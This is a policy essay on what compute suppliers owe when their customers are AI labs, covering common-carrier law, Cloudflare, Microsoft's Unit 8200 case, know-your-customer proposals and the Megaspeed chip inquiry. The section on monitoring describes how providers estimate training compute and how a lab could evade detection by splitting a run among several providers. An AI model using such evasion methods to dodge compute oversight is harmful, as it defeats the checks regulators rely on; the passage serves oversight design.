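Suppliers to AI labs can receive particular notice in several ways. Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess how much catastrophic risk its AI systems pose, given their abilities and its safeguards. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps in 2026 to pause training while they investigated safety incidents. A cloud company would probably notice if a large training run stopped, and could ask why. An Nvidia engineer working with a lab might hear that the lab's safety team had objected to the next run. Courts often treat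 what employees learn through their work as known to the company, so Nvidia could not safely rely on its managers' ignorance of the objection. Suppliers can also receive particular notice of chip diversion, as with the inquiry into Nvidia's customer Megaspeed.

The November report on employees' fears falls between the two kinds. It names OpenAI and Anthropic and says that their strongest unreleased models are the problem, but it doesn't say which models or describe the tests they failed. Any company supplying either lab now has a reason to ask about those models, but not yet enough evidence to stop supplying it.

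In June 2026 Amazon told the White House that it was worried about Anthropic's Fable model, and the government then imposed an export control, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon was putting its own money at risk, because it owns part of Anthropic. The charitable explanation is that what it saw in Fable had genuinely alarmed it. Some analysts were more cynical, because Amazon also sells rival models.

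Both explanations could be true. A supplier that competes with its customer has a reason to exaggerate the danger, so a government should check the claim independently and hear the lab's side. Some reports suggested that Amazon had gone to Anthropic first. A supplier should do so unless the danger is too urgent to wait, because the lab may already know about the problem or be able to fix it within days.

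## Should compute be sold like electricity, to anyone who pays?

When Amazon warned the White House about Fable, it was judging a customer's product. An electricity company probably would not have known that the model existed. Supporters of the utility view want compute suppliers to act more like electricity companies and leave dangerous AI to the government.

### The duty to serve

From the Middle Ages, English courts required certain businesses, including inns, ferries, mills and blacksmiths, to serve anyone who came, because a traveller turned away by the only inn, for example, might have nowhere else to sleep. In 1683 a court applied the same rule to a man who carried goods for hire, a business lawyers call a common carrier. Public utilities, a later and related kind of business, supply necessities such as water or electricity. A utility is often the only supplier in its area because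 a second set of pipes or wires would be wasteful.

The duty to serve is worth little without some control over prices. As Sitaraman explains in *Deplatforming*, a history of how American carriers and utilities have excluded people, a company that could charge whatever it liked could get rid of a customer by quoting an absurd price. Regulators therefore came to set many utilities' prices, usually by working out how much money the company needs:

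$$\text{revenue} = \text{operating costs} + r \times \text{capital invested}$$

Here $r$ is the rate of return the regulator allows. If $r$ is 9%, a power company with $1 billion of yearly costs and $5 billion invested in plants and wires may collect $1.45 billion a year.

A company that accepts these rules usually escapes blame for what its customers do. If the law doesn't let it turn customers away, it hasn't chosen to help any particular one. It also tends to know very little about them. For example, an American railroad was not liable for carrying illegal liquor if it had no reasonable grounds to know what was in the package.

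But carriers and innkeepers never had to serve everyone. An innkeeper could turn away a brawler, a guest who couldn't pay, or anyone once the rooms were full. Railroads could refuse explosives. Bruce Wyman, who collected the American cases in a 1911 treatise, concluded that a carrier could exclude people for misconduct but not for being "disagreeable" or "immoral". Carriers sometimes had a duty to refuse, and Sitaraman notes that courts have treated letting a dangerously drunk passenger on board as negligence.

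### The case for neutral compute

In *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, Ramzanali (2026) calls cloud computing "an essential utility" because the economy and national security depend on it. The best reason for treating it as one is to keep a few private companies from deciding which AI projects go ahead. Nobody elected them to hold such a veto, and they may be tempted to misuse it. A cloud company that trains its own models could invent a safety concern about a rival lab just before the rival's launch, and the lab would struggle to prove that the concern was made up.

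Small customers have the most to fear from being dropped by a supplier. A startup with four employees or an exiled opposition newspaper can't send lawyers to negotiate, as a lab with a $100 billion contract can. If somebody powerful complains about them, the supplier's easiest response is to drop them.

Neutrality also makes a supplier predictable. A lab that signs a ten-year contract needs to know what would get it cut off, and it can't know that if the supplier's executives can cut it off for anything they come to dislike. The public also disagrees about which uses of AI are acceptable, so there is a good case for letting legislators decide, because voters can remove them but can't remove Nvidia's board.

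These arguments appeal to people with very different politics. The conservative legal scholar Richard Epstein, in AEI's *Should Platforms Be Treated as Common Carriers*, would apply the carriers' neutrality principle to online speech as well as to trade. Opponents of corporate concentration, such as Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, start from how few companies control parts of the AI supply chain.

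The early law applied to businesses that held themselves out as open to the public, including inns, most of which weren't monopolies. So the objection that a lab can switch to another cloud is weaker than it seems. Competing suppliers can also all come under the same pressure in the same week.

### Parler and Cloudflare

After rioters attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, Apple and Google removed the app of Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, from their stores, and Amazon Web Services stopped hosting the site. Parler sued Amazon, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler came back online with another host about five weeks after Amazon cut it off.

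Sitaraman thinks Amazon's decision to cut off Parler fits the old tradition fairly well, though many people saw it as political censorship. Amazon had published terms of service, warned Parler about posts that incited violence, and cut it off when the posts stayed up. Amazon also had no social network of its own to protect. Its motives would be harder to trust if it cut off a lab whose models competed with its own.

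Some supporters of stricter regulation of the big platforms did not want a rule requiring them to carry everything. After Parler's removal, the advocacy group Public Knowledge argued that such a rule was unnecessary for social networks, though it accepted that similar rules have a place elsewhere in communications.

Cloudflare has had much more trouble with its own decisions. The company protects websites from floods of junk traffic that would knock them offline, and by 2022 more than 20% of the web relied on it, according to Cloudflare. It stayed neutral about content for years, but in August 2017 it dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told his staff that the people behind the site were "assholes" and that he'd had enough, according to New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017).

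In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Prince gave a more careful public explanation, saying that the site had claimed Cloudflare secretly supported its ideology. He then explained why his own decision was dangerous. He argued that people should be able to know in advance the rules they will be judged by, and that courts and legislators have a legitimacy that companies lack. He also expected to find it harder to resist the next government that wanted a site taken down. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also warned of a dangerous precedent (Morris, 2017, *Daily Stormer Takedown Is ‘Dangerous’ for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation*).

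Prince was right about the governments. In 2019 Cloudflare also dropped 8chan, a forum where a gunman had posted before a mass shooting. In a 2022 post quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the company said that after both decisions many more authoritarian regimes had asked it to stop protecting human rights organisations, often citing Cloudflare's own reasoning. It concluded that this was "not a power Cloudflare should hold", and compared itself to a fire service, which puts out fires without checking a household's morals. Gizmodo Australia (2022) called social networks a better comparison, since people expect them to remove harmful material.

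Within days Cloudflare used the power again. It blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harassed people, and said there was an immediate threat to human life.

Wyman's distinction explains much of what looks like hypocrisy here. A common carrier may not drop a site because its owners are vile, but carriers have always been able to cut off a customer who is putting lives in danger. Cloudflare's mistake in 2022 was to promise stricter neutrality than inns and railroads ever practised.

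The comparison with compute isn't exact, because these disputes were about speech, and stopping a training run doesn't silence anyone in the same way. But the episode is a warning for anyone who disapproves of a lab and wants Nvidia or Amazon to drop it. Governments will notice, and some will name other customers they want dropped.

### Does Nvidia run an honest queue?

Nvidia's practice of filling orders in turn at a fixed price sounds like a utility's. In the interview with Patel, Huang called selling to the highest bidder "a bad business practice" and said that Nvidia never does it, because he wants customers to be able to depend on the price they were quoted. He denied a story that Larry Ellison of Oracle and Elon Musk had begged him for GPUs over dinner. He said that the dinner happened, but that they only had to place an order. He also rejected Patel's suggestion that Nvidia steers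 scarce chips to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave to keep them in business.

The blogger thezvi, who has no inside information, doesn't believe this account. He argues that for years Nvidia charged much less than buyers would have paid, so a place in the queue could decide whether a company survived. Powerful customers would surely have tried everything to move up, and a strict queue would have produced a different pattern of deliveries. He thinks Nvidia would allocate chips by price if it really didn't want to pick winners.

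Suppose, using invented figures, that Nvidia sells 100,000 chips at $40,000 each when buyers would pay $60,000. Each chip then sells at a $20,000 discount, and whoever decides which buyers get the chips is handing out discounts worth $2 billion.

Auctioning the chips would stop buyers from getting them below the market price, but the richest labs might then buy everything, which would defeat the aim of protecting small developers. Charging a fixed price and filling orders in turn is closer to how utilities operate. The weak point is that Nvidia can skip a buyer whose data center isn't ready. Skipping is sensible, and American regulators adopted a similar "first-ready, first-served" rule in 2023 for connecting power plants to the grid. But the grid's rules are public, whereas Nvidia judges readiness itself. An outside auditor could settle much of the argument over whether Nvidia fills orders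 fairly by comparing the dates of orders and deliveries.

Nvidia's support for CoreWeave and its investments in labs are harder to call neutral. Huang defended backing every lab by saying that nobody can tell which will succeed. He said Nvidia itself began as one of about 60 graphics companies, and that anyone would have ranked it the most likely to fail. That is a good reason for humility, but in practice supporting "everyone" means supporting the companies that Nvidia has noticed and thinks are worth the money.

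### What suppliers would have to give up

Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, sets out what a neutrality law would involve and includes the text of a sample bill. Cloud companies would have to offer the same access, price and quality to similar customers who want the service for a "lawful and reasonable use". The main sacrifices would be these:

- **Preferential allocation.** A provider couldn't reserve scarce capacity for favoured customers, and would have to publish its rules for refusing service and for deciding who comes first.
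- **Special deals.** Free credits for promising startups would go, along with discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. An exclusive arrangement like the one Microsoft once had with OpenAI would be hard to square with equal access.
- **Competing models.** Cloud companies would have to separate from businesses that make AI models and applications, with no shared staff or directors. Congress did something similar in 1906, when it stopped railroads from owning the coal mines whose coal they carried, since a railroad with its own mine has a reason to keep rival mines short of wagons.

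Under the bill, Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini. The bill leaves out companies that build data centers only for themselves, so a rich enough lab could still own all its compute. It also doesn't cover chipmakers. To claim neutrality on the same principles, Nvidia would have to sell its stakes in labs and offer its engineers' help to every customer on published terms.

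A regulator that treated Nvidia as a utility would probably order large price cuts. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia makes a net profit of about $261 billion a year. If the regulator allowed a 10% return, Nvidia would need about $2.6 trillion of invested capital to justify that profit, and it has far less. While chips are scarce, lower prices would mostly lengthen the queue. Once factories caught up, they would make frontier training cheaper, which is good for small developers but not obviously good for anyone worried about how fast the technology is moving.

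No big supplier has offered to accept a utility's obligations. The suppliers want a utility's freedom from blame, but they also want to choose their customers, set their own prices and own stakes in the AI companies that succeed. In *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, the law professor Teachout (2025) argues more broadly that treating AI as a neutral tool hides the power of the companies behind it.

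### Cutting off a dangerous installation

Even electricity companies don't sell to everyone who pays. In much of the United States, a utility won't connect a new building until an inspector approves the wiring, and it can disconnect a building that is likely to catch fire. Los Angeles has authorised its power department to cut off illegal cannabis growers. Under federal law, a telephone company must stop serving an illegal gambling business once the police notify it.

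Customers have protections too. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility must give people notice and a chance to object before it disconnects them. Massachusetts forbids utilities to cut off home heating in winter, even if the bill is unpaid.

A wiring inspector checks whether a building might burn down and spread fire to nearby buildings, regardless of the owner's character or plans for the electricity. For a frontier lab, the closest equivalent to bad wiring is an inability to contain its own models. A compute supplier could be neutral in the same way if it applied one published containment test to every frontier lab, warned those that failed and let them appeal to somebody independent.

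Mastercard has done something like this since 2021 by requiring sites that sell adult content to verify the age and identity of the people shown and to take down illegal material. Sitaraman compares this to the old carriers' right to insist that shippers pack their goods properly.

Serving every lawful customer is safe only where the law already deals with the danger. For electricity, inspectors enforce a code that a public authority has adopted. If no law sets a standard for how well a lab must contain its models, a neutral supplier leaves that decision to the lab, while a supplier that writes its own test becomes the private gatekeeper that the utility view was meant to prevent. Publishing the test and letting outsiders hear appeals would reduce that problem but not remove it.

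The customer's size also matters, because the fears about dissidents and startups mostly concern small buyers of compute, while the gravest dangers come from large ones. Power companies already treat the two differently. In 2025 Ohio's regulator let one utility charge large new data centers for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, because the utility has to build expensive lines for them. This seems compatible with a duty to serve, since every data center of that size faces the same terms. Compute suppliers could likewise question their biggest buyers more closely and remain neutral, as long as they asked every buyer of that size the same questions.

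## Who is responsible for what a customer does in the cloud?

Unlike an electricity company's customers, who use its power in their own buildings, a cloud company's customers run software on its machines, in its buildings, so provider and customer have to agree on who looks after what. The industry usually follows the shared-responsibility model, which divides security duties between them.

### Who secures what

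AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* distinguishes security "of" the cloud, which is Amazon's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. Amazon guards the buildings and maintains the hardware, the network and the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The customer protects whatever it runs there. Each side installs security updates for its own software and trains its own staff.

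The more of the system Amazon operates, the less the customer has to secure. The table includes Amazon's own examples and adds bare-metal servers, which come without any software, and hosted AI models, which the provider runs and the customer only sends questions to.

| Service | The provider looks after | The customer looks after |
|---|---|---|
| Bare-metal servers | Buildings, hardware, network | All the software |
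| Virtual machines (Amazon's EC2) | The same, plus the software that divides up the machine | Operating system, applications, firewall settings |
| Managed storage and databases (S3, DynamoDB) | The same, plus the operating system and platform | Its data, encryption choices and who has access |
| Hosted AI models | The same, plus running the model | Its questions, and what it does with the answers |

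A lab that trains a frontier model usually rents whole servers and brings its own software, as in the top rows. The customers that could do the most harm therefore tend to use the services where the provider is least involved with the software. A provider that hosts a lab's model is more like a shop selling the lab's product than a landlord, and it can reasonably be expected to watch for customers who misuse the model.

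### Why this doesn't settle moral responsibility

The shared-responsibility model divides the work of protecting the customer from intruders, which both the cloud provider and the customer want. It doesn't cover harm that the customer might do to other people, so it doesn't settle what a provider should do when it sees signs of such harm.

A provider could do its security job perfectly and still help with something terrible, since good security also protects a harmful project from interference. Under the model, nobody except the customer has to:

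- notice that a project endangers outsiders
- check what the customer says about its own safety tests
- warn the authorities or the people at risk
- decide that a job is too dangerous to continue, and stop it

That is acceptable for most customers. It fails when the customer is the danger, or when a lab has lost control of its model and doesn't know it. Cloud companies forbid harmful uses in their terms of service, but a ban does little if nobody checks whether customers obey it.

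### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers should have legal and ethical responsibilities for frontier AI. The shared-responsibility model covers only security. They want providers to secure the infrastructure, but also to keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules.

The paper's most useful finding is that a provider can learn a lot about a customer without opening the customer's files. It has identity and payment details, and its billing records show how many chips the customer rented and for how long. It also measures power use and the traffic between machines in order to maintain the equipment. Some providers record how heavily each chip is used.

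These measurements can often reveal what kind of job is running. Training a frontier model uses tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with heavy, regular traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. A model serving the public constantly exchanges data with the internet. A provider can also ask the customer what a job is for and investigate if the measurements don't fit the answer.

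The size of a job is easier to work out than its type:

$$C = n \times h \times 3600 \times p \times u$$

Here $n$ is the number of chips, $h$ is the hours they ran, $p$ is the most operations each chip can do in a second, and $u$ is utilisation, the fraction of that maximum the chips achieved.

Suppose each of the 100,000 chips in the earlier cluster can do at most 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that. Over 35 days, or 840 hours, the customer uses 84 million chip-hours and performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A provider that knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50% can still estimate the total at between 2.3 × 10²⁶ and 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is precise enough to distinguish a frontier training run from a university project.

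In an example from Heim and colleagues, 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 34% utilisation need around 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. This seems too long. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at that utilisation the cluster would pass the total in about 57 days.

### Where the estimates fail

The formula gives the customer's total, which might come from one big training run or ten smaller ones. To tell these apart, the provider has to classify the jobs. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that was 95% accurate at distinguishing ten types of AI model, but warn that a 5% error rate could be far too high in practice.

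Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are frontier training runs, and its classifier misclassifies 5% of the frontier runs and 5% of the other jobs. It will flag nine or ten frontier runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six flags will be false alarms. A flag therefore justifies asking the customer about the job, but not switching off its machines.

The patterns also change as training methods change. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model generates huge numbers of answers during training, which can make the job look more like ordinary use. A customer can also disguise a job, though this usually wastes expensive computing time.

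Customers can also split a job among several providers. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard at the frontier, because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the reporting threshold were just above the current generation, a lab would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. But this assumes the full tenfold increase. With a threshold of 10²⁶, a lab could hide the example run among four providers by moving the partly trained model every 11 days. To detect this, Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total used. Providers would also have to share some information with one another, which raises problems of confidentiality and competition law.

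None of these measurements can show what data a lab trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. To find out, a provider would have to read the customer's code and data, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable. A lab whose provider builds rival models has good reason to agree. Governments can also demand the data a provider collects. In 2022, American authorities used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give them access to at least 42,000 accounts.

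Confidential computing, which uses a sealed area of a chip, may eventually help by confirming that a lab ran a certain test without revealing anything else. In 2024 this was still largely a research project.

A more basic problem arises when the provider and the lab are the same company, or when one owns much of the other. Both then gain from rapid progress and, according to the paper, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Google's records of its own training runs therefore need an outside check.

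### The reporting rules that disappeared

Heim and colleagues built their policy proposals on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. Owners of very large clusters, roughly 100,000 H100s or more, had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

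President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department's rule for cloud companies, which would also have required identity checks on foreign customers, was still a proposal. It rested partly on a 2021 order that Trump left in place. The technical part of the paper doesn't depend on these policies, so a provider can still make the same measurements, but it can no longer cite the 2023 order to explain why it is asking.

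### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is an Israeli military intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to America's National Security Agency. Its dealings with Microsoft in 2025 show how a provider can miss, or overlook, what a customer is doing on its machines.

In May, Microsoft (2025) said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza, or had broken the company's terms of service. The review followed media reports and employee protests, and involved interviews with dozens of staff and an outside firm. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the military did on other companies' clouds.

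Critics thought Microsoft was contradicting itself. Hossam Nasr, a former employee quoted in eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?*, said it was denying harm while admitting that it didn't know how customers used its technology. Microsoft could truthfully say it had found no evidence of harm even where it couldn't look, but its partial view gave it little basis for also saying it believed it had kept its human rights commitments.

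On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit every day to build it a separate, customised area of Azure. By that July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

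Microsoft told +972 Magazine that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians, that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. An intelligence source found it hard to believe that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, at least, had not known. The source said "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", since the unit had told those managers that it was running out of space for audio files.

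Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had disabled certain storage and AI services (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, which included information about the storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, and did not open any of the military's files.

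According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*, the final findings matched the interim ones, and nobody examined what the military had stored. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that Microsoft also promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts.

### What Microsoft could have known

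The gaps Microsoft admitted to in May concerned other people's machines, but the recordings were reportedly stored on Microsoft's own. Some of the records that persuaded the company in September must already have existed in May. Microsoft may have missed them in its first review because it was looking for evidence of harm in general, whereas the Guardian named a specific unit, place and type of file. Smith thanked the newspaper for information that Microsoft could not have obtained without breaking its privacy commitments.

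That is a fair point about the content of the recordings, but Microsoft didn't need to hear the calls to ask why an intelligence unit wanted a customised space for huge amounts of audio. A supplier that designs such a space has an ideal opportunity to ask, and much stronger grounds for asking than with an ordinary customer. The public evidence doesn't show whether senior managers knew the answer or avoided finding out.

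### What cutting off the service achieved

Microsoft acted 50 days after the Guardian's report, and only selectively, since it kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel. EFF, the digital rights group that had warned against Cloudflare's removal of the Daily Stormer, argues that Google and Amazon can no longer pretend such action is impossible. EFF's two positions can be reconciled, because the Daily Stormer was publishing opinions, while Unit 8200 was recording other people's conversations.

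The practical effect may have been small, and the project probably continued without Microsoft. Israeli officials said the unit had backed up its data before the cut-off and that the army had lost no capability (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*). The unit reportedly moved the recordings to Amazon within days of the Guardian's story (JNS, *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*).

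A lab could save its work even more easily. The trillion-parameter model described earlier would fill about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with the Israeli military's 11,500. But a lab that copies its model still needs somewhere to run it, and tens of thousands of connected AI chips are much harder to replace than storage. Cutting off compute would therefore slow a frontier lab more than cutting off storage slowed Unit 8200. A lab that knows a cut-off is coming has time to make other arrangements, so a provider that suspects immediate danger may have to pause the job before it finishes investigating.

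Berger thinks technology companies have to act as a check on surveillance because courts and officials tend to defer to security agencies. But Berger also worries about private companies being able to switch off part of a state's security system. Berger asks whether a company that objects to surveillance on Azure should also object to the same agency using Word or Excel. Supplying Azure is quite different from supplying Word. Microsoft sells much the same copy of Word to everyone and usually can't see what people do with it, whereas it reportedly customised Azure for Unit 8200, and it kept the service running every day.

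### Selling a chip and renting one

If a dealer sells a van and later learns that the buyer is using it to smuggle people, the dealer can call the police but can't take the van back. A rental company that learns the same thing has to decide whether to extend the rental, and if it does, it can't claim that it didn't know how the van was being used.

Nvidia is in the dealer's position once it has delivered its chips, although it can still withhold engineers, software updates and the next order. A cloud company is in the rental company's position, and it can also monitor the customer's usage. If it gets convincing evidence on day 10 of the 35-day run that the lab can't contain its model, it will be supplying the remaining 60 million chip-hours, or 71% of the total, knowing the danger. The cloud company has a stronger duty than the chipmaker because it is still contributing and can stop.

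The chipmaker still has some responsibility. Like an arms maker, it has to ask most of its questions before delivery, while the cloud company should ask before it signs a customer and keep asking afterwards.

If control brings duties, suppliers might try to give up some of it. They could sell machines instead of renting them, or adopt encryption that prevents them from seeing anything. Some of this would be legitimate, because customers have a right to privacy. But a provider that gives up its view of a frontier customer to avoid responsibility comes close to wilful blindness, since it could still measure how much computing the customer uses without reading any files.

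A stronger duty doesn't require providers to cut customers off at the first sign of trouble, because the evidence may be wrong and a hospital may depend on the lab's model. Providers usually can't shut down one model without seeing the customer's code, but they can ask for an explanation, limit the number of chips or suspend part of an account, as Microsoft did.

Responsibility depends on who operates the machines, and that may not be their owner. OpenAI will lease systems that Nvidia owns in Ohio, but if another company runs the site, Nvidia may be no more able to see or stop a training run there than if it had sold the chips. In that case, the company running the site has the stronger duty, even if it doesn't own any of the chips.

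## How thoroughly must a supplier vet its customers?

A supplier can't question a customer about safety, or cut it off, without knowing who the customer is. In know-your-customer checks, a seller establishes who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. American law already requires exporters to make some of these checks, and banks to make more. How thoroughly a chipmaker must check its customers became publicly debated in 2026, when details emerged of a US investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips.

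### Red flags

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the American export controls that cover AI chips. Before a company ships a controlled product abroad, it has to find out whether shipping there requires a licence, whether the buyer is on a government list of restricted companies, and whether the buyer plans a forbidden use, such as building missiles.

The bureau also tells sellers to watch for "red flags", signs that a sale may not be what it seems. A buyer might avoid saying what a machine is for, order equipment that doesn't suit its business, or turn down the installation and repairs that customers normally want. In May 2025 the bureau added signs specific to AI chips, such as a data center that can't show it has enough electricity and cooling for its order. A seller that notices a red flag has to ask about it. If the answers don't remove the doubt, the seller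 should hold the order or go to the bureau.

Some of Nvidia's defenders say the company could not have known where its customers sent its chips. Geraghty (2026), in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, replies that the law obliges exporters to ask questions, verify the answers and stay out of suspicious deals. He is right about sellers that have reason for suspicion, but under the bureau's general guidance, a seller who sees no red flags can normally rely on what the buyer says. The general duty is therefore mostly to respond to red flags, and a seller that learns little about its customers will see few of them.

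Export law limits this problem by defining "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from wilful blindness, but a seller that is merely incurious is harder to catch.

### A proposal borrowed from banking

In 2023, American cloud companies had no obligation to verify who was renting their AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checks modelled on those that banks use against money laundering. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

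1. The government sets a threshold in total computing operations, at first around the amount used to train GPT-4, and revises it regularly.
2. When a customer approaches the threshold, the cloud company collects its incorporation papers and the names of its directors and of anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. The company checks these against official registries.
3. The customer explains in general terms what the computing is for, and who else will use it if it plans to sublet.
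4. The cloud company watches for usage that doesn't match the explanation, and reports high-risk customers to the government.

Few customers would reach step 2. Egan and Heim expected the first threshold to catch only a handful of models, whose developers could easily pay for the paperwork. They accepted that a provider would struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose without looking at private data.

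The history of banking holds some warnings about customer checks. For more than a decade, regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Criminals used shell companies to hide who owned an account. The checks also cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

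Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese companies, partly because a cloud company, unlike a seller, keeps control of its chips. They also thought American cloud companies would lose business under a ban while China built up its own capacity. They wanted the government to find out who was renting what before it decided whom to exclude.

The scheme proposed in 2023 has not become law. The Commerce Department's proposal for identity checks on foreign cloud customers never took effect. A California bill, SB 1047, would have made operators of large clusters identify their biggest customers and ask about their purposes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added due-diligence procedures for advanced chips. That same month it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government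 never enforced. A year later the bureau loosened its policy, saying it would consider case-by-case licences for selling chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. These export rules all concerned where chips went and who got them. None included the more ambitious part of the 2023 scheme, which was to give the government a view of frontier development at home.

### Megaspeed, from inquiry to hearing

Investigators suspected that Nvidia chips bought by Megaspeed had gone to China in breach of export controls. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) quotes Megaspeed's reply that it ran a "legitimate and lawful business".

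The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) published an official timeline on November 16, 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. That apparently wasn't the first request. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers the authorities had sought records in late 2024.

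In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Later events are less certain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, summarises a *New York Times* report that Teter emailed the Commerce agents in August 2025 to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior official over them, had allowed Nvidia to contact them. The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler instructed the agents to handle the case by the book. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work.

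Some officials thought the emails broke procedure. But companies' lawyers often talk to investigators, and the Justice Department has an obvious role in a criminal case, so the order of events doesn't prove that Nvidia got the inquiry stopped. Teter also phoned Kessler that summer to ask whether his bureau was involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

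Bloomberg also found Malaysian trade records that list Megaspeed as importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after the ban. Nvidia says the ban never lapsed, and that Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements. The records don't establish that Nvidia sold those chips to Megaspeed, because server makers also sell Nvidia hardware. But if the records are accurate, Nvidia's ban didn't keep its newest products from a customer it had stopped trusting.

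The chip count is also disputed. Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg found that Nvidia had given American officials a figure that was 50,000 too low for chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. Two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that, but said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses holding the missing equipment.

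Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, after admitting a relationship with Alice Huang, who isn't related to him. Such a relationship could create a conflict of interest in vetting customers, because an employee who doubts a customer's paperwork may hesitate to hold up the order if the boss is close to someone who runs the customer. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation. Jensen Huang was chief executive again by December 3, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information.

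Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed. Singapore has barred her from returning. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. The Straits Times reports that Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people. As of November 11, nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

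### What Huang told the Senate

At the hearing, Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying earlier when he said Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. He answered that "it was not a lie", because he had believed Megaspeed wasn't diverting chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). When Senator Mike Rounds asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, Huang said that during inspections Megaspeed's people "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

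A customer's refusal to let a supplier look inside a box is a very clear warning sign, and stopping sales was the right response. But the accounts of Nvidia's reasons don't quite match. Teter had reportedly told a White House official in mid-2026 that Nvidia dropped Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. Both reasons could have played a part, though only the refusal relates to where the chips were.

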